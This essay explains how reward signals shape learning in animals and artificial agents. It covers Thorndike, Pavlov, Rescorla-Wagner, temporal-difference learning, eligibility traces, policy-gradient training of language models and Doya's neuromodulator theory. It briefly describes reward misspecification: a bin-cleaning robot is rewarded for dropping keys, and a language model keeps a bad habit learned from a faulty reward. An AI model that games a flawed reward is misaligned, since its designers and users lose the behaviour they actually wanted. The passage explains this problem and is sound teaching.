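# Reward signals and hormone-like modulation as a model for how artificial agents learn

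## Rewards, associations and chemical signals: the basic ideas

Animals and artificial agents can both learn from the consequences of their actions. In a brain, chemicals such as dopamine help to strengthen or weaken learned associations, which link a situation or cue to an expectation or action. Engineers get a similar effect in artificial agents with reinforcement learning. After each action, the training process receives a number, called the reward, and adjusts the agent so that actions that brought high rewards become more frequent. Some researchers have also given artificial agents simulated hormones. Most of the vocabulary comes from earlier biological experiments on cats and dogs.

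### Learning what to do and learning what to expect

Edward Thorndike, an American psychologist, shut cats in boxes that opened when the animal turned a button or worked some other catch. In *Animal Intelligence*, Thorndike (1911) summed up what such animals learn in his law of effect. When an animal responds to the same situation in several ways, the responses closely followed by satisfaction become more firmly connected with the situation and more likely to recur. Discomfort has the opposite effect, and the stronger the satisfaction or discomfort, the larger the change. He defined a satisfying state as one that the animal does nothing to avoid and often acts to reach or keep, so an observer can identify it without guessing at feelings.

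The law selects responses after they occur. Thorndike argued that a trapped cat does whatever its nature and its past have connected with that kind of difficulty, and that the relief strengthens whichever response happened to bring it. Timing therefore matters a great deal. Thorndike imagined four boxes whose doors open one, five, fifty and five hundred seconds after the cat turns the button. The cat would learn the first most quickly and would almost certainly never learn the last. He also reported that an electric shock ten or twenty seconds after an act has little or no effect on that act. Repetition matters too, which he called the law of exercise. A mildly satisfying response that an animal makes often can become more firmly fixed than a very satisfying one that it makes rarely.

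The Russian physiologist Ivan Pavlov moved the opening of a dog's salivary duct to the outside of its cheek so that he could measure the saliva. He then repeatedly started a metronome and gave the dog food straight afterwards. *Conditioned Reflexes* (Pavlov, 1927) describes a demonstration in which the metronome alone then produced eleven drops of saliva in 45 seconds. Dogs salivate from birth when food is in their mouths, but they salivate at the sight of food only through experience. Puppies raised on milk alone did not salivate at the sight of bread or meat until they had eaten it several times.

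The order of events was decisive. One dog heard a loud buzzer 374 times, each time 5 to 10 seconds after its food, and never began to salivate at it. When the buzzer started before the food, a single pairing was enough.

In classical (or Pavlovian) conditioning, an animal learns that a cue predicts an outcome, as when Pavlov's dog learned to expect food that came whether or not it salivated. In operant (or instrumental) conditioning, an animal learns that its own action produces the outcome. Thorndike's cat, for example, had to act to get out of its box and obtain food.

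### How a network stores an association

Thorndike placed the learned connection at the synapse, the junction where one nerve cell passes a signal to another. He could only guess at what made one synapse stronger than another, such as a more permeable membrane or a lower electrical resistance. Physiologists can now measure this strength. Gerstner, Lehmann and colleagues (2018), in *Eligibility Traces and Plasticity on Behavioral Time Scales*, define it by the size of the voltage change that a signal produces in the receiving cell, which correlates closely with the volume of the small spine on which the synapse sits. In an artificial network, the counterpart is the weight, a number that multiplies the signal passing from one unit to the next. Learning changes these strengths. If the connections from cells that respond to a metronome to cells that drive salivation grow strong enough, the sound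 alone will trigger salivation.

What makes a connection grow? In 1949 the psychologist Donald Hebb proposed that when one cell repeatedly takes part in firing another, the first becomes more effective at firing the second. The popular version is "cells that fire together wire together". Frémaux and Gerstner (2016), in *Neuromodulated Spike-Timing-Dependent Plasticity, and Theory of Three-Factor Learning Rules*, write the general form as

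ẇ = H(pre, post)

where w is the strength of the connection, ẇ is the rate at which it changes, "pre" is the activity of the sending cell, "post" is the state of the receiving cell, and H is some function of the two. Nothing else enters the rule.

Frémaux and Gerstner illustrate this serious limitation with a rat in a T-shaped maze. At the junction, one group of cells in the hippocampus is active because of where the rat is, and another in the striatum, a deep region involved in choosing actions, is active because the rat is turning left. The two groups fire together, so Hebb's rule strengthens the link between "at the junction" and "turn left" by the same amount whether the left arm holds cheese or nothing. A rat that learned only in this way would come to favour whatever it happened to do most. Hebbian learning can fit a network to regularities in its surroundings, but the rule contains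 no term for whether a change is useful. *Brain-Inspired Machine Intelligence* (2023), a survey of biologically plausible learning rules, likewise judges Hebbian rules not directly useful for modelling how behaviour is learned. Also, if every joint firing changes a connection, new associations soon overwrite old ones.

The usual remedy is to add a third factor to the rule, a signal that depends on how the action turned out. The link from the junction to the left turn then strengthens when cheese follows, and stays the same or weakens when it does not. Because the cheese arrives seconds after nerve impulses that lasted milliseconds, theorists assume that recent activity leaves a fading record at the connection, called an eligibility trace. The signal also seems to follow the prediction error, the difference between the reward received and the reward expected, more closely than the reward itself.

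### Transmitters, neuromodulators and hormones

A signal about success or failure has to reach many connections at once, but most signals between nerve cells do not reach that many. A fast transmitter such as glutamate acts between two cells. Özçete, Banerjee and Kaeser (2024) explain in *Mechanisms of neuromodulatory volume transmission* that the sending cell releases it directly opposite the receiving cell's receptors, tens of nanometres away, and that the effect follows within about a millisecond.

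A neuromodulator, by contrast, spreads from where it is released and acts on any cell within range that has suitable receptors, changing how that cell responds or learns. Dopamine is the standard example and serotonin is another. Most of the brain's dopamine comes from cells in the midbrain. Their fibres branch so densely in the striatum that they take up roughly 3% of its volume. The fibres have many small swellings that hold dopamine, and only about 1% of these form a close contact with a particular receiving cell.

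A single release of dopamine still has a small range. *Dopamine and Noradrenaline in the Brain; Overlapping or Dissociate Functions?* gives a figure of up to 8 micrometres in the striatum, which is far wider than the gap at a synapse but less than the width of many nerve cells. Dopamine becomes a regional signal because groups of dopamine cells can fire in bursts together. In the model that Özçete and colleagues favour, the small clouds of dopamine from many release sites then overlap and reach receptors that no single site would reach alone.

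Neuromodulators are also usually slower. *Impact of distinct neurotransmitter release modes on neuronal signaling* reports that their effects last seconds, minutes or longer. But speed distinguishes them less reliably than reach, because cells in slices of brain tissue begin to respond to dopamine within tens of milliseconds.

Glands release hormones into the blood. A hormone can act on any tissue that has receptors for it, including the brain, and its effects build up over minutes to days. Familiar examples include cortisol, which the adrenal glands release under stress, and the sex hormones.

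The terms "hormone", "neurotransmitter" and "neuromodulator" describe what a chemical does, and one chemical can have several of these roles. Acetylcholine is a fast transmitter where nerve meets muscle but mainly a neuromodulator inside the brain. The adrenal glands release some dopamine, but in the brain dopamine acts chiefly as a neuromodulator, and it would be wrong to call it a hormone there. In an artificial agent, "hormone-like modulation" refers by analogy to a slowly changing variable, shared across much or all of the network, that alters how the network acts or learns. No chemical is involved, and in some designs the variable resembles a neuromodulator more than a hormone.

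### The parts of a reinforcement-learning agent

Like the rat in the maze, an artificial agent has to change according to how its action turned out. The standard textbook is Sutton and Barto's *Reinforcement Learning* (2018). To introduce the terms, suppose an engineer wants a robot to put rubbish in a bin.

The situation, which textbooks usually call the "state", is the information the robot has at a given moment, such as a can on the floor to its left, an empty gripper, and the bin by the door. Its actions are what it can do next, such as rolling forward, turning, or closing the gripper. The reward is the number the training process receives after each action, here 1 when an item lands in the bin and 0 otherwise. The engineer writes a reward function, a rule that sets the reward for each outcome, rather than assigning the numbers by hand. Her rule uses a weight sensor under the bin and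 gives 1 whenever the weight goes up.

The robot's policy is its learned rule for choosing actions. At the start the policy is close to random, and the robot may take a long time to drop a can into the bin. When it succeeds, the training process makes the actions that led to the reward of 1 a little more probable in the situations where the robot took them. Over many attempts, the robot becomes likely to grasp a can within reach and to open its gripper over the bin, although nobody has shown it the right movements. This process is very nearly the law of effect, except that a numerical reward replaces satisfaction.

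The value of a situation is the total future reward that the agent has learned to expect from it. If there is one can to clear and clearing it brings a reward of 1, the value is the estimated chance of success from that situation. A situation can therefore have a value before it has produced any reward. Holding the can above the bin might have a value of 0.95, and standing across the room with the can still on the floor might have a value of 0.4, because the robot often drops things on the way.

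Situations with the same reward can have different values. In a classic teaching problem that Sutton and Barto use, a car with a weak engine has to get out of a valley. The reward is −1 at every moment until the car reaches the goal, whether the car is in a good position or a bad one. The learned values differ between positions because each is in effect an estimate of the time left to reach the goal, and an agent that moves towards better values gets out.

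Value and policy roughly correspond to the two kinds of conditioning. A value links a situation to an expectation, as the metronome became linked to food, while a policy links a situation to an action, as the inside of the box became linked to turning the button. Animals and many artificial agents learn both at once.

### Reward, reinforcement and pleasure

Sutton and Barto's teaching slides describe value systems as "hedonism with foresight". Value systems do involve foresight, but hedonism concerns pleasure, which is not part of the definitions above. Ordinary speech often confuses reward, reinforcement and pleasure. A reward is an event, such as receiving food or water, or, for an artificial agent, a number. Reinforcement is the strengthening of whatever led to the reward. Pleasure is a feeling that may or may not accompany them.

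Neuroscientists have not always kept these apart either. *Dopamine signals for reward value and risk* defines rewards as things that animals approach, learn from and choose, and that bring positive feelings. *Distinct cholinergic circuits underlie discrete effects of reward on attention* divides reward into pleasure, reinforcement and motivation, which are connected but separable.

The best evidence that wanting a reward is separate from liking it comes from work on dopamine, which many researchers in the 1980s took to be the chemical of pleasure. Robinson and Berridge (2024), in *The Incentive-Sensitization Theory of Addiction 30 Years On*, describe the experiments that changed their minds. Rats lick their lips at sweet tastes and gape at bitter ones, much as human infants do. Rats that had lost 98 to 99% of the dopamine in the striatum never ate, drank or pursued any other reward on their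 own, and would have starved with food beside them. Yet when experimenters ran a sweet solution into their mouths, they licked their lips as much as normal rats. Robinson and Berridge concluded that dopamine drives the pursuit of rewards, which they call "wanting", but is not needed for liking them. Lip-licking is only an outward sign of pleasure, but people can report what they like, and patients with Parkinson's disease, who are short of dopamine, gave normal ratings of how much they liked sugar and milkshakes. The evidence now leans clearly against the idea that dopamine produces the pleasure of a drug, though some prominent addiction researchers still write as though it does.

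Drugs can also influence behaviour without any pleasure that the user notices. In one experiment that Robinson and Berridge describe, cocaine users could press one button for salt water or another for a dose of cocaine so low that they felt nothing and their hearts showed no response. They said that both buttons were worthless and often insisted that they had tried the two equally, but they had pressed the cocaine button more. Robinson and Berridge call this unconscious wanting, while the researchers who found much the same with a very low dose of morphine called it reinforcement without felt effects. Under either label, a drug can keep people working for it when they report no enjoyment. Similarly, the robot's 1 is a reward and it reinforces, but neither fact is evidence that the robot enjoys anything.

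Reinforcement does not guarantee benefit either. Thorndike wrote in 1911 that what satisfies an animal is often good for it, but not reliably, and he named overeating and drunkenness among the most powerful satisfiers of human beings. He speculated that the nerve cells that do the learning keep the connections that favour their own life processes at that moment, so learning helps the whole animal only as far as its body is arranged so that what benefits the cells also benefits the animal. The details of his explanation have not lasted, but reward and benefit can still differ. In the robot's case, the engineer has to make them coincide. Suppose the robot's arm brushes a table and somebody's keys drop into the bin. The weight goes up, the reward function gives 1, and the training process strengthens the movements that came just before, as it would have done for a can. The signal strengthens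 what preceded it, whether or not that was good for the agent, for its designer or by any moral standard. This leaves the question of what has to be true of a brain or a machine for the behaviour that earns reward to be worth having.

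## Theory: how one reward signal can change the right associations

When a rat finds cheese, or a training process gives a robot a reward of 1, that single event has to guide changes in a very large number of connections. The first problem is how much to learn from the reward, because an animal learns nothing new from a reward it fully expected. The second is which connections to change, because most of them had nothing to do with obtaining the reward. Psychologists had a good answer to the first problem by 1972. The second, which theorists call credit assignment, has a rough solution that brains could plausibly use and a more exact one that engineers use for artificial networks.

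### How much to learn: the prediction error

Pairing a cue with food does not always make an animal learn about the cue. Suppose a dog has heard a tone before food so often that it salivates at the tone. The experimenter then repeatedly presents a light together with the tone, followed by food. When the light later appears alone, the dog responds weakly. A dog that had the same number of pairings of light and food without the tone would respond more strongly. The tone already predicted the food, so the light gave the first dog no new information about the food. Psychologists call this effect blocking, and Leon Kamin described it in 1968.

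Robert Rescorla and Allan Wagner proposed a rule in 1972 that explains blocking. A textbook, *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience*, gives it in a slightly simplified form. The animal's expectation is the sum of what the cues in front of it predict:

r̂ = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + …

Here x₁ is 1 if the first cue is present and 0 if it is absent, w₁ is the strength of the association between that cue and the reward, and r̂ ("r-hat") is the reward the animal expects in total. Once the outcome is known, the strength of each association changes by

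Δw = η × x × (r − r̂)

where r is the reward that came and η (eta) is the learning rate, a number between 0 and 1 that sets the size of the step. The part in brackets is the prediction error. The x means that only cues that were present can gain or lose strength. Navarro, in *RW1972*, writes out the original version, which has two rates in place of η, one for the cue and one for the outcome.

Suppose a single cue starts with a strength of 0, the reward is 1 and the learning rate is 0.5. On the first trial the animal expects nothing, so the error is 1 and the strength rises by half of that, to 0.5. On the second trial the error is 0.5 and the strength rises to 0.75. On the third the error is 0.25 and the strength rises to 0.875. The reward is the same each time, but the animal learns less from it on each trial. If the reward then fails to come, the error is 0 − 0.875 = −0.875, and the strength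 falls by half, to about 0.44.

With two cues, the same arithmetic produces blocking. If the tone has a strength of 1 and the light has a strength of 0, the animal expects 1 and receives 1, so there is no error and it learns nothing about the light. Unlike Thorndike's law of effect, the rule also predicts that cues can lose strength even when they are followed by reward. If the tone and the light are trained separately until each has a strength of 1, then presented together with the usual reward, the animal expects 2 and gets 1. The error is −1, and both strengths fall to 0.5. Experiments confirm that responses to each cue then weaken, even though the animal has received more food. *Computational Foundations of Cognitive Neuroscience* compares the animal to a barista who usually gets a dollar from each of two regular customers but receives only one dollar in total when they arrive together.

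The Rescorla-Wagner rule also has a mathematical justification, because it changes the strengths in the direction that reduces the squared error, (r − r̂)², fastest. Engineers use versions of this method, called gradient descent, to train nearly all large artificial networks.

However, the rule fails to explain some animal behaviour. An animal that has repeatedly heard a tone with no consequence is slower to learn later that the tone predicts food. Under the rule, it should have learned nothing from those first presentations, because it expected nothing and nothing came. Animals can also change their response to a cue that is absent. After a tone and a light have together preceded food, further training with the tone alone weakens the response to the light. One fix is for the model to track the uncertainty of each strength as well as the strength itself. Repeated exposure then lowers the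 learning rate for a familiar cue, and when two cues have preceded a reward together, evidence that one predicts the reward lowers the strength of the other.

A different failure concerns unlearning. A response that has disappeared after many trials without food often returns by itself after a rest, and animals relearn an old association faster than they learned it the first time. A single number for each association cannot represent that history, because a strength that has fallen back to 0 is identical to one that never rose.

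### Why the error moves from the reward to the cue

The Rescorla-Wagner rule treats a trial as one moment in which the cues and the outcome occur together, so it cannot explain a common finding. After an animal learns that a light predicts food, it will begin to respond to a tone that comes before the light, even on trials with no food. The tone predicts only the light, but the animal has learned that the light is a sign of food. The rule gives the tone no way to gain strength because the reward on those trials is 0.

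Temporal-difference learning, which Richard Sutton developed in the 1980s, deals with this by changing what the learner predicts. Instead of the next reward, it predicts the value of a situation, which includes rewards further ahead:

V(s) = the expected total of r₀ + γr₁ + γ²r₂ + …

In this formula, s is the situation, r₀ is the reward at this step, r₁ the reward at the next step, and so on. The discount factor γ (gamma) is a number between 0 and 1 that makes later rewards count for less. If γ is 0.9, a reward two steps away counts for 0.81 of its full amount. You can think of γ as the probability of surviving until the next step.

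No animal can wait for an endless series of rewards before correcting its estimate, but it can check the estimate one step at a time. The value of the present situation should equal the reward that arrives plus the discounted value of the situation that follows. The temporal-difference error is the amount by which it does not:

δ = r + γV(s′) − V(s)

where δ (delta) is the error, V(s) is the estimate before the step, and V(s′) is the estimate for the new situation, s′. The learner then adds ηδ to V(s). If γ is 0, the middle term disappears and the rule is the same as Rescorla and Wagner's. In the case of the tone and the light, r is 0 but the value of the light is above 0, so δ is positive and the tone gains value. The gain does not last if the food never returns, and with enough pairings the tone can even become a sign that no food is coming.

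The earlier example, with a reward of 1 and a learning rate of 0.5, can now include an error at the cue as well as at the reward. For simplicity, we set γ to 1 and assume the animal cannot predict when the cue will come. The value of the moment just before the cue then stays close to 0, because most moments like it lead to no reward. There is no reward yet when the cue appears, so the error is the cue's value. The error when the reward is due is the reward minus the cue's value.

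| Trial | Cue's value before the trial | Error when the cue appears | Error when the reward is due | Cue's value after the trial |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0 | 0 | +1 | 0.5 |
| 2 | 0.5 | +0.5 | +0.5 | 0.75 |
| 3 | 0.75 | +0.75 | +0.25 | 0.875 |
| 4 (no reward) | 0.875 | +0.875 | −0.875 | 0.44 |

On each rewarded trial, the errors at the cue and at the reward add up to 1, because the animal starts out expecting nothing and receives a reward worth 1. Learning shifts the error from the reward to the cue without changing the total. Once the animal has learned that the cue reliably precedes the reward, the reward itself produces no error. Dopamine neurons in monkeys show much the same shift, including a dip in activity when an expected reward fails to come.

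With a longer sequence, the error moves back one step at a time. Suppose a tone comes before a light and the light comes before the food, with the same learning rate. On the first trial, the only error is at the food. On the second, it is divided equally between the light and the food. An error of 0.25 first appears at the tone on the third trial. By the fifth, the errors are 0.69 at the tone, 0.25 at the light and 0.06 at the food. The value of each situation is updated using the one after it, so value takes several trials to reach the beginning of the sequence.

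A fully predicted reward thus produces no error and no further learning, but the animal may still want it. De Font-Reaulx (2026), in *Evidentialism about Reward*, points out that reward has two roles in the standard theory, updating the agent's estimates and being what the agent tries to obtain, and argues that these roles are separate in living creatures. The equations above describe only how the estimates are updated.

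### Which connections to change: the eligibility trace

A prediction error supplies a size and a direction, but no address. The three-factor rule gets the address from the eligibility trace, the fading record of recent activity at each connection:

Δw = η × δ × e

Here w is the strength of one connection and e is its trace, which rises when the sending and receiving cells are active together, as in Hebb's rule. The third factor is δ, the prediction error.

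Gerstner and colleagues describe the trace as a temporary chemical state inside the synapse. It does not show up in ordinary electrical recordings, because the strength of the connection has not yet changed. The third factor, perhaps a burst of dopamine, converts the trace into an actual change in strength. This factor may reach a whole region of the brain, but it changes only the connections that have a trace when it arrives.

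Suppose the trace starts at 1 and has a time constant of 1 second, which means that it falls to about 37% of its size in each second. A connection that was active 0.5 seconds before the signal still has a trace of 0.61. One that was active 2 seconds before has a trace of 0.14. With a learning rate of 0.5, their strengths change as follows:

| Prediction error | Connection active 0.5 seconds before | Connection active 2 seconds before |
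|---|---|---|
| +1 | +0.30 | +0.07 |
| 0 | 0 | 0 |
| −1 | −0.30 | −0.07 |

Both connections strengthen when the outcome is better than expected and weaken when it is worse, but the more recently active one changes over four times as much. When the outcome is exactly as expected, neither changes, however fresh its trace.

The best length for a trace depends on how long actions take. Gerstner and colleagues give the example of a baby who reaches for a bottle of milk and succeeds only on the third attempt. If the attempts are a second apart and the milk comes immediately after the third, a time constant of 1 second gives the three attempts traces of 0.14, 0.37 and 1, so the reward strengthens the successful movement most. With a time constant of 10 seconds, the traces are 0.82, 0.90 and 1, and the baby learns the two failures almost as well as the success. A trace much shorter than a second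 would vanish before a reward that came a second after the movement. Theorists therefore predicted that traces for learning simple actions would last between about 0.2 and 2 seconds.

They made this prediction when there were hardly any measurements. Gerstner and colleagues review the experiments that followed, and the closest match comes from the striatum. There, researchers activated the sending and receiving sides of a synapse together and released dopamine at different times. The synapse grew if the dopamine came during the pairing or up to about a second after it. Dopamine had no effect 4 seconds after the pairing or about a second before it began. In the cortex, researchers found traces that lasted several seconds. Strengthening a connection there required noradrenaline, and weakening it required serotonin.

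The evidence for the three-factor rule is good in the striatum, where the rule matters most for learning actions, but not every part of the brain follows it. *Behavioral Time Scale Plasticity of Place Fields* reports that one kind of learning in the hippocampus does not fit any three-factor rule that requires both cells to be active at the same moment. Its model of that learning uses a trace that depends only on the sending cell.

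Modellers have used the idea for decades. An artificial-life program of 1996 had a similar trace, and Ehsani and Cheng (2026), in *Online Preplay and Offline Replay Optimize Action Selection*, use one in a simulated animal that learns its way to a reward. Cells that represent places connect to cells that represent directions of movement, and each connection changes at the rate

ẇ = c(n − b)

where c is the trace, n is the concentration of the neuromodulator, and b is a baseline. A connection can grow only when n is above b, so the connections that strengthen are those that were active on the way to the goal. In this model, though, the trace only ever increases when cells fire together, whichever fires first, and such a rule would make connections grow without limit. Ehsani and Cheng therefore let the inhibitory circuits learn as well, and they rescale each cell's connections during rest so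 that the total stays constant.

### Causes and bystanders

The trace limits learning to connections that were active at about the right time, but it does not pick out the ones that helped. If the rat happens to twitch an ear as it turns left, the connections that produced the twitch and the turn have the same trace. If cheese follows half a second later with an error of +1, both connections gain 0.30.

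A single reward cannot separate the left turn from the twitch, but many rewards can, as long as the rat does not always twitch when it turns left. Suppose the rat turns left on half of its runs and twitches on half of them, independently, and the cheese is always on the left. The average reward is then 0.5. If the signal is the reward minus this average, it is +0.5 after a left turn and −0.5 after a right turn. The connection for turning left is eligible only on left turns, so it gains 0.5 on half of the runs, or 0.25 per run on average, ignoring the learning rate and the fading of the trace. The connection for twitching is eligible equally often on runs with and without cheese, so its gains and losses cancel on average.

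The rule works only if the average reward is subtracted from the signal. If the signal were the bare reward, the twitch connection would gain 1 on the quarter of runs in which the rat both twitched and turned left, and it would never lose anything. It would grow by an average of 0.25 per run even though twitching has no effect on the reward. Frémaux and Gerstner show more generally that, when the baseline is the average reward, the average change in a connection equals the covariance between the reward and the joint activity of the connection's two cells. This covariance measures how far the reward and the joint activity rise and fall together. With any other baseline, connections unrelated to the reward also change on average, and the rule no longer works properly.

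The baseline must also be specific to the current task. An animal might alternate between an easy task, in which it earns 0.9 on average, and a hard one, in which it earns 0.1. If it compared every reward with its overall average of 0.5, nearly everything it did in the easy task, including mistakes, would seem better than expected and grow stronger. In the hard task, its best attempts would usually count as failures. Frémaux and Gerstner report that an agent with a single running average learns neither task, and that keeping a separate average for each solves the problem.

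Learning by covariance is slow because any one trial can strengthen the wrong connection. Frémaux and Gerstner estimate that such rules typically need thousands of trials. Rules that use the temporal-difference error can learn from a few, if the brain already represents the situations usefully. Even thousands of trials will not help if the rat twitches on every left turn, because the twitch then predicts cheese as well as the turn does. The rat will keep the useless habit unless something makes it vary its behaviour.

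### The update that trains language models

A language model is an artificial network that writes text in small pieces called tokens, each of which it picks at random according to probabilities that it has computed. In reinforcement learning, the training process gives the model a prompt, lets it write an answer, and scores the answer with a reward function. For a mathematics problem the reward might be 1 for the correct result and 0 otherwise. The training process then applies a policy-gradient update, which in its simplest form is

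Δθ = η × (r − b) × ∇ log π(a | s)

Here θ (theta) is the set of all weights in the network, r is the reward, and b is the baseline. The policy π gives the probability of writing the answer a to the prompt s. The last factor, the gradient, contains one number for each weight, which measures how much the logarithm of that probability would rise if the weight rose slightly. The weights change so that the model becomes more likely to repeat an answer that scored above the baseline and less likely to repeat one that scored below it.

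Suppose a model has a single weight w and answers "yes" with probability p = 1/(1 + exp(−w)) and "no" otherwise. The weight starts at 0, so p starts at 0.5. "Yes" is correct, and the baseline and learning rate are both 0.5. If the model answers "yes", the reward is 0.5 above the baseline and the gradient of log p is 1 − p, or 0.5. The weight therefore increases by 0.5 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.125, which raises p to about 0.53. If the model answers "no", the reward is 0.5 below the baseline and the gradient of log(1 − p) is −0.5, so the weight again increases by 0.125. The baseline lets the model learn from failures as well as successes.

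Group relative policy optimisation, a popular method, has the model write several answers to the same prompt and uses their mean reward as the baseline. Suppose four answers earn rewards of 1, 0, 0 and 0. The mean is 0.25 and the standard deviation, a measure of how spread out the rewards are, is 0.433. Subtracting the mean and dividing by the standard deviation gives the correct answer a score of +1.73 and each wrong answer −0.58. If three of the four had been correct, each correct answer would have scored +0.58 and the wrong one −1.73, so an answer with the rarer result always has the larger effect. If all four answers earn the same reward, every score is 0 and the model learns nothing from that prompt.

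Comparing answers within a prompt solves the problem of easy and hard tasks, since each prompt has its own average. But this average is a different kind of expectation from the one in temporal-difference learning, where the learner stores a prediction and stops learning once it is accurate. A group average is calculated only from the current answers' rewards, and individual answers can keep scoring above or below it as long as their rewards vary.

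In the basic method, every token in an answer gets the same score, so the update can reinforce bystanders. If a correct solution contains a detour, a polite phrase or a harmless wrong step, those become more likely too. As with the rat's ear, they fade only if they occur as often in bad answers as in good ones.

### How far this resembles the brain's rule

In both updates, a single number multiplies a separate quantity for each connection. The number measures how much better or worse things went than some standard. *Meta-SpikePropamine*, a paper on networks of simulated nerve cells, lists a prediction error and an "advantage" (the engineers' word for how far a score is above or below the baseline) as candidates for this number, the third factor.

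In one family of brain models, the trace can be the gradient rather than just resemble it, when the action is a single cell's firing. Frémaux and Gerstner explain how theorists derived a three-factor rule by applying the policy-gradient method to a nerve cell that fires partly at random. The trace in that rule records how often the two cells were active together, minus how often that would be expected. The gradient in the one-weight model has the same form, because 1 − p is what the model did minus what it was likely to do.

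In a network with many layers, gradient training and three-factor rules differ in which connections they change. To find the gradient for a weight deep inside a language model, the computer works backwards from the answer through every later layer, a procedure called backpropagation. Each weight gets its own number based on its actual effect on the answer, so a weight that was active but made no difference gets 0. Under a three-factor rule with a broadcast chemical such as dopamine, a connection that was active at the right moment changes whether or not it made a difference. The training of a language model can therefore reward useless words, but backpropagation spares useless connections, which dopamine alone does not do.

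Gerstner and colleagues point out that to use backpropagation, a brain would need a separate error signal for each cell and a finely tuned circuit to carry those signals back from the output. Some theorists have shown that feedback through fixed random connections produces similar, though not identical, learning. Others combine a broadcast signal with a second signal from attention that marks the relevant cells. These proposals show that brains might do better than they would with a broadcast signal alone, but they are models rather than observations of brains.

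The two also differ in how they assign credit over time. A synaptic trace fades within seconds, so an early action gets little credit for a late reward unless learned values connect them. The training computer keeps a complete record of the answer and, in the basic method, gives the first of ten thousand tokens the same score as the last.

Finally, an animal keeps learning throughout its life, whereas engineers usually train a language model and then release it with its weights fixed. If a user praises an answer, the model can take account of the praise for the rest of the conversation because it is part of the input, but the weights do not change. The company may later use the conversation for further training, as a separate step. Brains also have something like separate phases, and in Ehsani and Cheng's model the connections continue to change during rest without any reward. But the same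 connections are used again afterwards and can still be corrected. A rat that learned to turn left for cheese will gradually stop if the cheese moves, while a language model that learned a bad habit from a faulty reward function will keep it until somebody trains it again, whatever its users tell it.

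## Theory: how hormone-like signals change learning and what counts as a reward

The equations so far use fixed numbers for the reward from a piece of cheese and for the learning rate, but in an animal both can change from hour to hour. Cheese is worth more to a hungry rat than to a full one, and a rat that has just smelled a cat may ignore the cheese. Hormones and neuromodulators cause many of these changes, and theorists have tried to work out which quantities in the learning rules these signals alter.

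### Four places where a signal can act

Suppose a chemical builds up in a rat's blood while the rat goes without food, and reaches its whole brain. It could change the reward, so that the same piece of cheese is more rewarding. It could change the learning rate, so that the rat learns more from each piece. It could change how strongly nerve cells respond to their inputs (their gain), so that a faint smell of cheese has the effect of a strong one. Or it could favour one kind of behaviour, so that the rat looks for food instead of sleeping.

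Doubling the reward and doubling the learning rate have the same effect on the first trial, but not in the long run. The table shows the Rescorla-Wagner rule applied to a cue that starts with a strength of 0.

| | Strength after 1 meal | Strength after 10 meals | Final strength |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reward 1, learning rate 0.1 | 0.10 | 0.65 | 1 |
| Reward 2, learning rate 0.1 | 0.20 | 1.30 | 2 |
| Reward 1, learning rate 0.2 | 0.20 | 0.89 | 1 |

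A higher learning rate helps the rat reach the same expectation sooner, while a larger reward changes the expectation it reaches. If the chemical then falls back to its old level, ordinary cheese produces an error of 1 − 2 = −1, and the rat has to lower its expectation from 2 to 1.

Gain and current behaviour affect learning less directly, by changing what the rat experiences. A hungry rat that searches both arms of a maze may find cheese in the right arm, while a frightened rat that stays in its nest learns nothing about either, even if its rewards and learning rate are the same. The choice of input can also matter for human infants, who attend to faces and voices more than to other things. *Why AI systems don't learn and what to do about it* (2026) describes this as an inborn selection of data that helps them learn language and social skills.

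### Doya's proposal

The learning robots of the 1990s depended on a few settings, such as the learning rate, that an expert had to adjust by trial and error for each task. The neuroscientist Kenji Doya thought this was why most of them worked only in the laboratory, since even simple animals adjust themselves to new surroundings. In *Metalearning, Neuromodulation and Emotion* (1999), he suggested that neuromodulators adjust such settings in animals, and he published the full theory in 2002. Lee, Liebana Garcia and colleagues, in *Lifelong Reinforcement Learning via Neuromodulation* (2024), call it arguably the most influential attempt to match brain chemicals with the parts of a learning algorithm.

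| Chemical | Quantity in the algorithm | Effect of a higher value |
|---|---|---|
| Dopamine | Prediction error, δ | Stronger reinforcement of what just happened |
| Serotonin | Discount factor, γ | Delayed rewards count for more |
| Noradrenaline | Inverse temperature, β | Choices become less random |
| Acetylcholine | Learning rate, η | New experience replaces old more quickly |

Dopamine carries the error itself, the δ of temporal-difference learning, while the other three chemicals control how the animal calculates the error, learns from it or acts. Doya also suggested that many mental disorders arise when these learning systems run out of control.

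Changing the discount factor can reverse a choice even when the rewards stay the same. Suppose a rat can take a reward of 2 now or wait for a reward of 10 that is five steps away. With a discount factor of 0.9, the later reward is worth 10 × 0.9⁵, or about 5.9, so the rat should wait. With a discount factor of 0.5, it is worth 10 × 0.5⁵, or about 0.3, so the rat should take the 2. The preference switches at a discount factor of about 0.72. If Doya is right, a fall in serotonin could therefore make an animal impulsive without changing how much it values either reward in itself.

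Setting the discount factor, γ, as high as possible makes learning harder. *Chapter 9. Meta-Learning*, from a course at the Okinawa Institute of Science and Technology (OIST), where Doya works, explains why. An agent that earns 1 at every step has a value of about 1/(1 − γ), which is 10 when γ is 0.9 and 1,000 when γ is 0.999. Small mistakes in such large values can affect the prediction error much more than a single reward does. The chapter suggests setting γ to 1 − 1/n when the goal is about n steps away. For five steps this gives 0.8, which makes the later reward worth 3.3, still more than the 2. Circumstances also limit how far ahead it is useful to look. Doya (2008), in *Modulators of decision making*, gives the example of an animal that has to find food before sunset.

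The inverse temperature controls how closely an animal's choices follow its values. In the usual formula, the probability of choosing an action a is

p(a) = exp(βQ(a)) / Σ exp(βQ(b))

where Q(a) is the value of that action and the sum runs over all the available actions, b. When β is 0, every action is equally likely. With the discount factor at 0.9, waiting is worth 5.9 and not waiting is worth 2. The rat then waits 60% of the time if β is 0.1 and 98% of the time if β is 1. A low β wastes rewards when the rat's estimates are right, but a rat that always takes the option it thinks best may never discover that another is better. Engineers therefore often start with a low β and raise it as the agent learns.

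Raising the gain of nerve cells can have the same effect as raising β. If the cells that represent the two options respond twice as strongly, the difference between their responses doubles, so the choice becomes less random. Lee and colleagues describe a theory that noradrenaline sharpens the responses of nerve cells in this way.

A higher learning rate makes learning faster but less stable. Suppose an animal fully expects a reward of 1 after a cue, and the reward stops coming. After five trials, an animal with a learning rate of 0.5 expects only 0.03, while one with a learning rate of 0.1 still expects 0.59. Now suppose the reward has always come at random on half the trials, and both animals expect 0.5. A single reward raises the fast learner's expectation to 0.75 and the slow learner's to 0.55, although the chance of reward has not changed. To average over roughly the last N outcomes,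 OIST recommends a learning rate of about 1/N.

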